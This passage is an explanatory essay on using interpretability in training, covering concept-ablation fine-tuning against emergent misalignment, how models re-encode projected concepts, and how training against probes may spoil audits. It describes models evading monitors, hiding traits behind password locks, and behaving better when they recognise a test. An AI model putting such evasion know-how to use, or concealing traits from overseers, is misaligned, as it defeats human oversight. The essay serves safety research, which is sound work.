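If *V* = (1, 0), the projection turns an activation of (3, 4) into (0, 4) and a gradient of (2, 1) into (0, 1). Later layers can't use the first number, and earlier layers get no signal to change it. After training, the researchers remove the projection, so later layers can use the first number again. Its value may have changed during training, because updates to earlier layers for other reasons can shift it.

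### A direction that covers part of the concept

Suppose the concept lies along (0.8, 0.6), but the researchers ablate (1, 0). For each unit of the concept, (0, 0.6) remains, which training can still use. The gradient toward the concept shrinks to 0.6 of its former length, and a step of a given length along it has 0.6 of its former effect, so at first the model learns the concept at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the usual speed. The model keeps whatever it learns along the second axis when the researchers remove the projection.

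Whether slowing the concept down is enough depends on what else would fit the data. Let *b* be the amount of the concept learned and *z* the amount of a harmless lesson that fits the data equally well, with the loss

*L* = ½(*b* + *z* − 1)².

The trait (*b*) and the harmless lesson (*z*) both start at zero and grow in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − *b* − *z*. If they grow equally fast, each ends at 0.5. If ablation slows *b* to 0.36 of the speed of *z*, *b* ends at about 0.26, roughly half its value without ablation, and *z* ends at about 0.74. Further training changes neither because no error is left. Without a harmless lesson, the same ablation only delays the trait, and *b* still reaches 1.

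This is consistent with Nanda's view that the method works "somewhat" where the model can learn a wanted generalisation instead. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also supports it, with a derivation for a simple linear network that is penalised for relying on a fixed direction. In this network, a new encoding of the concept grows in proportion to the correlation between the concept and the model's remaining error, so it stops growing once the model fits the data.

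### Tests against emergent misalignment

The original experiments trained models on insecure code, the standard case of emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that ablating principal components reduced general misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, measured with the ablation removed.

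Drake and Eberstadt ran an independent test on Qwen2.5, keeping fine-tuning orthogonal to a single direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this cut misaligned answers by about two thirds, from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, while the model kept its coding skill. With a random direction instead, the rate was 4.4 per cent.

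In his own test, Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on data containing bad advice. Before this training, he had the model read identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and derived a small set of "persona" directions from the differences in activations. Projecting these directions out throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7 per cent to zero, while projecting out a random set of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Projecting out the persona directions only when an already misaligned model was answering questions removed about a third of the misalignment, so most of the benefit came from changing what the model learned.

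However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice, and its adherence to the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf computed adherence from the same alignment scores as the main result, so adherence had to fall when alignment rose across the board. Still, as with preventative steering at high intensity, the failure to learn the advice makes the result weak evidence of a selective defence. A model trained on benign data under the same projection kept full adherence, so the projection did not block all learning, although that result has the same measurement problem.

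Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser in one domain may itself be part of the persona. If so, the model could not fit the data by learning something harmless, and sceptics would expect it to find another way to encode the persona. It did not do so in these runs, which is some evidence against the sceptics. But any training loss that the model could reduce only by encoding the persona would keep favouring such an encoding for as long as training continued. Comparing the training loss with and without the projection would show how much of that loss remained.

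Drake and Eberstadt expect removing the direction to work when the persona is a shortcut to some covert task, such as writing insecure code, and to backfire when the data are openly harmful. In support of the second prediction, they found that steering a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24 to 50 per cent. Steering along random directions did not have this effect.

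Steering away differs from projection, though, because it subtracts a fixed amount, which the weights can offset. In the toy loss for preventative steering, setting *e* to −1 makes training end at *a* = 2, so the finished model has twice the trait. A projection removes whatever the weights add along the chosen direction, so adding more does not lower the loss. Nadaf's result on bad advice suggests that this difference matters, although he used a different model size and fine-tuning method.

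### Blocking the activations or the gradient

McGrath's warning in Goodfire's essay is only about projecting a concept out of the gradient, which he says "will eventually fail" if the data require the concept. Grant and colleagues found that it could fail within one pass through the evil data, where removing the gradient's component along the evil persona vector, with no other defence, lowered the evil score only from 90.0 to 89.6. When Nadaf projected his persona directions out of the weight gradients, misalignment was 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without the projection.

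The team that developed concept-ablation fine-tuning later tested its two effects separately and got a more mixed result. The table shows what each version does to the activation (3, 4) and the gradient (2, 1), and how it performed on the two models from the original experiments.

| Version | Later layers receive | Earlier layers receive | Reduction in misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | Large in both models |
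| Activations only | (0, 4) | (2, 1) | Slightly less than full ablation in one model, none in the other |
| Gradient only | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | Most of the full effect in the model where the activations-only version failed |

The developers call it an open question why one effect dominates in each model. Part of the answer may be that the gradient-only version prevents earlier layers from learning to write the concept but lets later layers learn to use it. If a later weight multiplies the first number, which is still 3, training can increase that weight. Full ablation sets the number to zero, so the weight doesn't affect the loss and its gradient is zero.

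This could explain why neutralising the gradient had so little effect in the experiment by Grant and colleagues. A model trained on openly evil answers probably already represents evil when it processes them, and may only need to learn to act on that representation. Insecure code contains no statement of malice, so a model trained on it may first have to learn to represent the author as malicious, and a gradient projection can hinder that learning.

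The ablated directions also differed. Grant and colleagues used a single persona vector. Removing the gradient's component along that vector left nearly all of the training signal intact, because most of the gradient is unrelated to it. The developers used principal components of the changes produced by fine-tuning, so they blocked directions that training was likely to use. They acknowledge that the gradient-only version depends on knowing these directions in advance.

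The task may matter just as much, since the evil answers left the model little to learn besides evil, while the insecure code gave it something narrower to learn. Grant and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter model, much smaller than either of the developers' models. Separating these explanations would require testing both kinds of direction on both datasets in the same model.

The effect of the activations-only version may depend on the model's initial activation along the ablated direction. *Persona Vectors* suggests that ablation can work as preventative steering, because a harmless model's activation along an "evil" direction may be negative. If the activation is normally −2, setting it to zero has the same effect as adding 2. If the data fit best when later layers receive zero, ablation already supplies that value, so no gradient remains along that direction.

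Now suppose the activation is normally zero, but a value of 2 would fit the data best. Later layers still receive zero no matter how much earlier layers write along the direction, but in this version the gradient keeps pushing the earlier layers to write more. The trait then appears when the projection is removed. This would explain the model in which the activations-only version failed. Researchers could check by ablating the directions in each original model, without training, and seeing whether its answers become more or less misaligned.

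### Where a projected concept can go

The clearest evidence of another encoding comes from image classifiers. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire trained the vision model DINOv2 to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the training images, every land bird appeared against land and every water bird against water, so the model could use either the bird or the background to predict the label. They tried several ways of erasing the background from the model's activations during training.

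At layer 9, simple projection reduced the original linear probe to chance, but a non-linear probe could still detect the background. With LEACE, a method that makes the average activations for the two backgrounds equal, the AUROC of a refitted linear probe fell to 0.59 at that layer, while that of a non-linear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

A concept can survive in this way because equal averages don't imply identical activations. Suppose the activations (*x*, *y*) are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often for land backgrounds, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often for water backgrounds. Both averages are (0, 0), and no linear probe can separate the two groups. A network can still separate them by computing |*x* + *y*|, which is 2 for land and 0 for water, in one step as ReLU(*x* + *y*) + ReLU(−*x* − *y*). Later layers can therefore recover a concept that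 the projection seemed to have removed.

When the researchers erased the background at the last layer instead, even the non-linear probe failed, which they interpret as real erasure. Ablation at a single middle layer may therefore be especially easy to get around. The experiment means that a failed linear probe is poor evidence that ablation has worked, though it doesn't show that language models get around ablation in the same way.

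The concept can also move to a new direction. When Fel and colleagues penalised the model's reliance on a fixed background direction, training moved the background to another direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from about 85 to 95 per cent. Developers could update *V* in the same way, but they would have to do so as fast as the model re-encodes the concept. Each update also blocks the encoding the model has just learned, which raises the loss and renews the pressure to find another.

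Better initial directions might reduce the need to update them. When the vision model's weights below the penalty were frozen, penalizing a direction computed as a difference of averages gave about 90 per cent accuracy on the hardest group, while penalizing a trained probe's direction gave about 80 per cent. So the direction that best detects a concept may be the wrong one to suppress. In a similar experiment on chest X-rays, sets of eight directions worked better than single ones.

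However, covering more of a concept can also affect related concepts. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a language model from learning individual formatting habits, such as bold text or tables, by filtering the data or changing the reward. Many interventions also suppressed the other habits. Those based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but reduced formatting less overall, perhaps because the autoencoder had split each habit into several features.

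Bhalla and colleagues treat concept ablation, steering and reward changes as related ways to "explain away" a concept so that training doesn't need to teach it. But they argue that steering at a specific layer gives the model "an incentive to fight the intervention". In their experiments, steering towards refusal during training made the refusal vector less effective afterwards, and recomputing the vector from the trained model restored only part of the effect. They did not test ablation, but it may create a similar incentive because it also fixes the layers and directions in advance.

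Another of Nadaf's experiments suggests a way to look for a hidden trait. He edited the weights of an already misaligned model to remove the persona directions, then measured how strongly he had to inject the persona to bring the misalignment back. The edited model needed the same injection strength as the unedited one, and about 97 per cent of its recomputed persona lay in the directions he had removed. Researchers could run the same test on a model trained with ablation and compare the result with that for the model before fine-tuning. If the ablated model needed a weaker injection, training had probably moved it part of the way towards the trait.

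## Whether interpretability can still audit a model it helped to train

Any search for a leftover trait needs a tool that still works on the trained model, and training may have made the tool unreliable. Machine learning researchers routinely guard against a similar problem by setting aside a test set, a collection of examples that the model never trains on, because a model can score well on its training examples without having learned anything general. Sceptics want developers to keep interpretability tools out of training in the same way. They argue that even if a method does remove a behaviour, a reassuring result from a tool used in training is no longer good evidence that the behaviour is gone. A participant in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* gives this as the specific reason for the "most forbidden technique" rule, saying that training with such tools "trains away your ability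 to interpret".

### How much a spoiled check matters

Using an interpretability tool in training can reduce the number of bad models and still make passing an audit with that tool weaker evidence that a model is good. In a hypothetical example, one training run in five produces a model with a hidden bad trait, and an interpretability test catches 90 per cent of these models with no false alarms. Out of 100 models, 2 bad ones and 80 good ones pass, so a model that passes has a 2.4 per cent chance of having the trait. If the developer also uses the tool in training, and this halves the number of bad models but makes the test miss 80 per cent of them, 8 bad models and 90 good ones pass. The chance that a passing model has the trait rises to 8.2 per cent.

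The result is different if the test was poor to begin with. Suppose it misses 80 per cent of bad models before anyone trains on it. Then 16 of the 20 bad models pass along with the 80 good ones, so 16.7 per cent of the models that pass are bad. If training on the test halved the number of bad models but made the test useless, 10 in 100 would be bad, which is an improvement.

Nanda thinks current tests are closer to the poor one. He writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that there are no lie detectors he trusts. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, and he considers its role there experimental and "non-load-bearing". Apart from probes that detect misuse, he says, nobody has really shown that using model internals achieves anything important yet. He hopes interpretability will become a trustworthy part of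 audits, but he doesn't want people in the debate to assume that it already is.

This reply is fair for today's tools, but training that spoils a weak tool might also spoil a better one built later on the same representations. Interpretability can also provide evidence that is hard to get otherwise. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview that Scott Alexander describes, Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of being under evaluation, and some misbehaviour increased. Anthropic could not easily have learned this from the model's answers alone, because a model that recognises a test may behave well in it. If Anthropic had trained against that representation, the experiment would have been much harder to interpret.

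Acting on audit results also puts some pressure on the tool. McGrath complains that developers work by "guess-and-check": they train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and train again. He would rather correct the model during training. In a LessWrong discussion on *themanxloiner's shortform*, a critic replied that guess-and-check is one of the best assurances that nobody is optimising internals to look good. The invented numbers partly support the critic. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts an independent run, the chance that a passing model is bad stays at 2.4 per cent, however many runs fail. It rises only if the adjustments carry over from one run to the next and happen to favour bad models that pass the test. This pressure is much weaker than that from a penalty at every training step, but it grows with the number of rounds.

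Another commenter in the thread predicted that Goodfire would make interpretability harder overall by training against whatever measures are available. McGrath answered that he would endorse such techniques in a frontier training run only after finding a strong solution to the test-set problem. The commenter welcomed this and came to favour research on how large the damage is, but doubted that Goodfire was the right organisation to do it, citing its commercial focus and the non-disparagement agreements it had asked employees to sign. McGrath accepted that this was a barrier to trust and said the company's standard paperwork no longer includes such agreements.

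### Holding back a tool or an earlier model

McGrath prefers to train with one set of interpretability techniques and test with another. In his essay for Goodfire, he argues that the two jobs suit different tools anyway, because a training tool runs throughout training and must use little compute, while an audit before release happens once and can be slow and thorough. He suggests using sparse autoencoders and similar decompositions of a model's activations or weights for training. For the audit, he would reserve activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and interpretability agents, which run their own experiments on a model. His optimism rests mostly on how capable he expects these agents to become, so the proposal depends partly on tools that don't exist yet.

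A developer could also keep a copy of the model from just before it began using interpretability in training. Under this proposal, the developer runs the safety evaluations on that copy, trusts the newer model no more than the old one, and releases the old model as widely as the new one. For high-stakes work, such as automated research, the two could run side by side. Researchers could still read the old model's internals, and they would shut down both models if the old one began to misbehave.

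This works only if the training never makes a model worse, which is not guaranteed. Tang and colleagues found that steering against sycophancy made one model they trained comply with more unsafe requests on one test. Publishing the old version would also defeat the purpose of circuit breakers, since attackers could use the unprotected model. For preventative steering and concept ablation, a better comparison than the old version is a twin trained on the same data without the method, which researchers can study but do not need to release. The old version has not seen the new data, so it would lack the trait whether or not the method worked.

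### Tests that could tell removal from concealment

No single test settles whether a behaviour is gone. Each can give a worrying result for an innocent reason, and each can miss something.

| Test | Worrying result | Innocent explanation | How concealment could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe on fixed text | It detects much less than before training | Ordinary training also shifts activations | Training blocks the behaviour after the layer that the probe reads |
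| Fresh probe on the same text | It still detects harmful text | The model recognises harm in order to decline | The information has moved to another layer or a non-linear form |
| Activations before and after training | The differences point to the trait | They reflect the subject of the training text | Varied training data dilute the trace |
| A different interpretability method | It finds a trait that the training tool misses | The method has mislabelled a feature | Both methods depend on the same directions |
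| Adaptive attack | Harmful answers return | An old ability remains, but training created no new hiding place | The attacker stops too early |
| Brief retraining | The behaviour returns quickly | The behaviour is easy to learn from scratch | A lock resists the chosen examples |

The frozen and fresh probes are most useful together. The frozen probe shows whether an existing monitor still works, and the fresh one shows whether the model's representations still contain the information. Both should be tested on fixed text at a known false-alarm rate. A probe that flags 5 per cent of harmful text is useless if it also flags 5 per cent of harmless text, but still quite informative if it flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless text.

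Examples for fitting a fresh probe can be hard to find. If the trained model no longer writes harmful answers, the auditor has to use answers from elsewhere, and the model may process text differently when reading it than when writing it. The probe may also detect harmful words rather than anything the model has computed about them. Fitting the same kind of probe to the word embeddings, before the model has processed them, would show how much of its accuracy comes from the words alone.

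Comparing activations before and after training can reveal something the auditor did not know to look for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens, halfway through the model's layers. They then found the words most closely associated with each average difference, and added the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions.

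For a model trained on financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks instead. They gave such results to an interpretability agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained for. It was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose as agents that could only talk to the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. This gives some support to McGrath's hopes for such agents.

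However, the trace is easy to lose. The researchers think it is a form of overfitting to whatever the training texts have in common, and mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed it. A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that a trait is gone, since the trace can disappear without any pressure to hide it. A visible trace is ambiguous after methods such as rerouting, which train on harmful text to suppress harmful answers, because the differences might point to harm whether or not the suppression worked.

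An adaptive attack tests what the model can still do, whatever its activations look like. Its value depends on the attacker's effort. Attacks designed against the circuit-breaker defence, for example, succeeded far more often than the original ones.

Brief retraining measures how close the model is to the behaviour. Suppose that a behaviour depends on an ability *c* and a gate *g* that lets the ability through, so that its strength is *gc*. Fine-tuning changes both to reduce the loss

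*L* = ½(1 − *gc*)².

The gradient on the gate is proportional to the ability, and the gradient on the ability is proportional to the gate. If the original training only closed the gate, leaving the ability at *c* = 1 and the gate at *g* = 0, the behaviour returns to half strength after 0.6 units of further training time. If it almost removed both, leaving each at 0.05, this takes 3.0 units.

Che et al. and Sheshadri et al. found fast relearning after unlearning, which is consistent with the capability being blocked rather than removed. But slow relearning doesn't prove that a capability was removed. When Le et al. added rerouting to a password lock, fine-tuning recovered little of the hidden performance, although the password still unlocked nearly all of it.

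### An invented audit

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer takes a model that answers harmful requests and trains it until it stops. On a fixed set of harmful texts, a frozen probe that flagged 95 per cent before training now flags 5 per cent, while a fresh probe flags 95 per cent. Both flag 1 per cent of harmless texts. The developer then fine-tunes the model on 20 harmful examples, and it answers harmful requests as often as it did at the start.

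The developer can conclude that the old probe no longer works as a monitor at its old threshold. Because the texts are the same, the cause is a change in the activations, not in the model's wording. A linear probe can still use the activations to separate harmful text from harmless text. The training is also easy to reverse, so anyone who plans to publish the model's weights or let customers fine-tune it should not rely on that training for protection.

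The fresh probe's result doesn't show that the model was still doing anything harmful before the 20 examples, because a model that recognises harmful requests and declines them would produce the same result. The training method also may not have caused the frozen probe to fail, since a model trained only on its outputs might have drifted just as far. Running the frozen probe on such a model would settle whether it did.

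The 20 examples are also hard to interpret without a control. If a comparable model that never gave harmful answers needs 2,000 examples to reach the same level, the trained model had kept most of what it needed. If the comparable model also needs about 20, the trained model's quick relapse is no evidence that anything survived. The developer should also test a copy that received ordinary refusal training. If that copy relapses after 5 examples, the new method has made the behaviour harder to recover than refusal training does, even if it has not removed it.

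If the fresh probe also flagged only 5 per cent, and the behaviour still returned far faster than in the control, the model would remain close to harmful behaviour, but linear probes would detect little sign of it. The next step would be to try non-linear probes and other layers, which is how Fel and colleagues found background information that linear probes had missed. If both probes flagged 95 per cent, the old monitor would still be usable, but the behaviour's quick return would be just as worrying.

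### Whether separate tools are independent

Keeping a tool out of training helps only if it can catch bad models that the tool used in training misses. Two tools that each miss 10 per cent of bad models will together miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if they always miss the same models.

For linear tools, the overlap depends on the angle between their directions. Suppose two probes have directions of length 1, harmful text scores 1 on each, and each fires above 0.5. If training against one probe moves the activations by 0.6 against its direction, its score falls to 0.4 and it stops firing. The score of the other probe, which was held out of training, falls by 0.6 times the cosine between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.25, the average among Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes, the held-out probe's score falls only to 0.85 and it still fires. If the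 cosine is 0.9, its score falls to 0.46 and it stops firing too.

A persona vector, a linear probe and a sparse autoencoder feature could all have nearly the same direction for malice, so training with one and auditing with another may not provide an independent check. Before relying on a held-out tool, a developer can measure the cosine similarity between its direction and the training tool's, or shift the activations along the training tool's direction and see whether the held-out tool's readings change.

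McGrath acknowledges that the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, and that a model may come to represent something in a way none of them can capture. He therefore puts more trust in activation oracles, which can in principle learn much more complicated patterns. But an oracle trained on the original model's activations is also a frozen tool, and it may misread activations that have since shifted. No tool can recover information from a layer that no longer contains it. Nanda says he doesn't know how probe training affects activation oracles.

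Nanda also suspects that the damage depends on what the developer trains for. Using internals to reduce needless error handling in a model's code seems harmless to him, but using them to prevent reward hacking is riskier because it might damage the detection of deception in general. Even training on an unrelated concept may not be safe, however, since *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano et al., 2025) found that learned evasion can carry over to monitors that were not used in training.

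Commenters on Nanda's post suggest that how a developer uses a probe may also affect other tools. One guesses that putting a probe's score in the reward is worse for auditing than passing gradients through the probe, because gradients would probably defeat only that probe, while a model that learns from reward might find a way of thinking that many probes miss. This guess reverses the usual ranking, and the limited evidence from Goodfire's hallucination experiment is against it, since the probes there still worked on the trained model.

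Another comment notes that developers have long trained on reward models, which score answers with what is effectively a linear probe on their last layer, without obvious harm to interpretability. The comparison is loose because a reward model normally scores an answer from its own activations, so changes in the trained model's activations can't raise the score unless they also change the text.

Developers could test a held-out tool by planting a known trait in several models, applying the training method, and checking whether the tool still finds what remains of the trait. However, the activation-difference experiments show that planting a trait by narrow fine-tuning can leave an unusually clear trace, so a tool that passes this test may fail on a trait that arose in ordinary training. Mixing in unrelated data makes the test more realistic but sometimes stops the model from fully learning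 the trait, so developers would have to confirm that the trait is present before concluding that the tool missed it.
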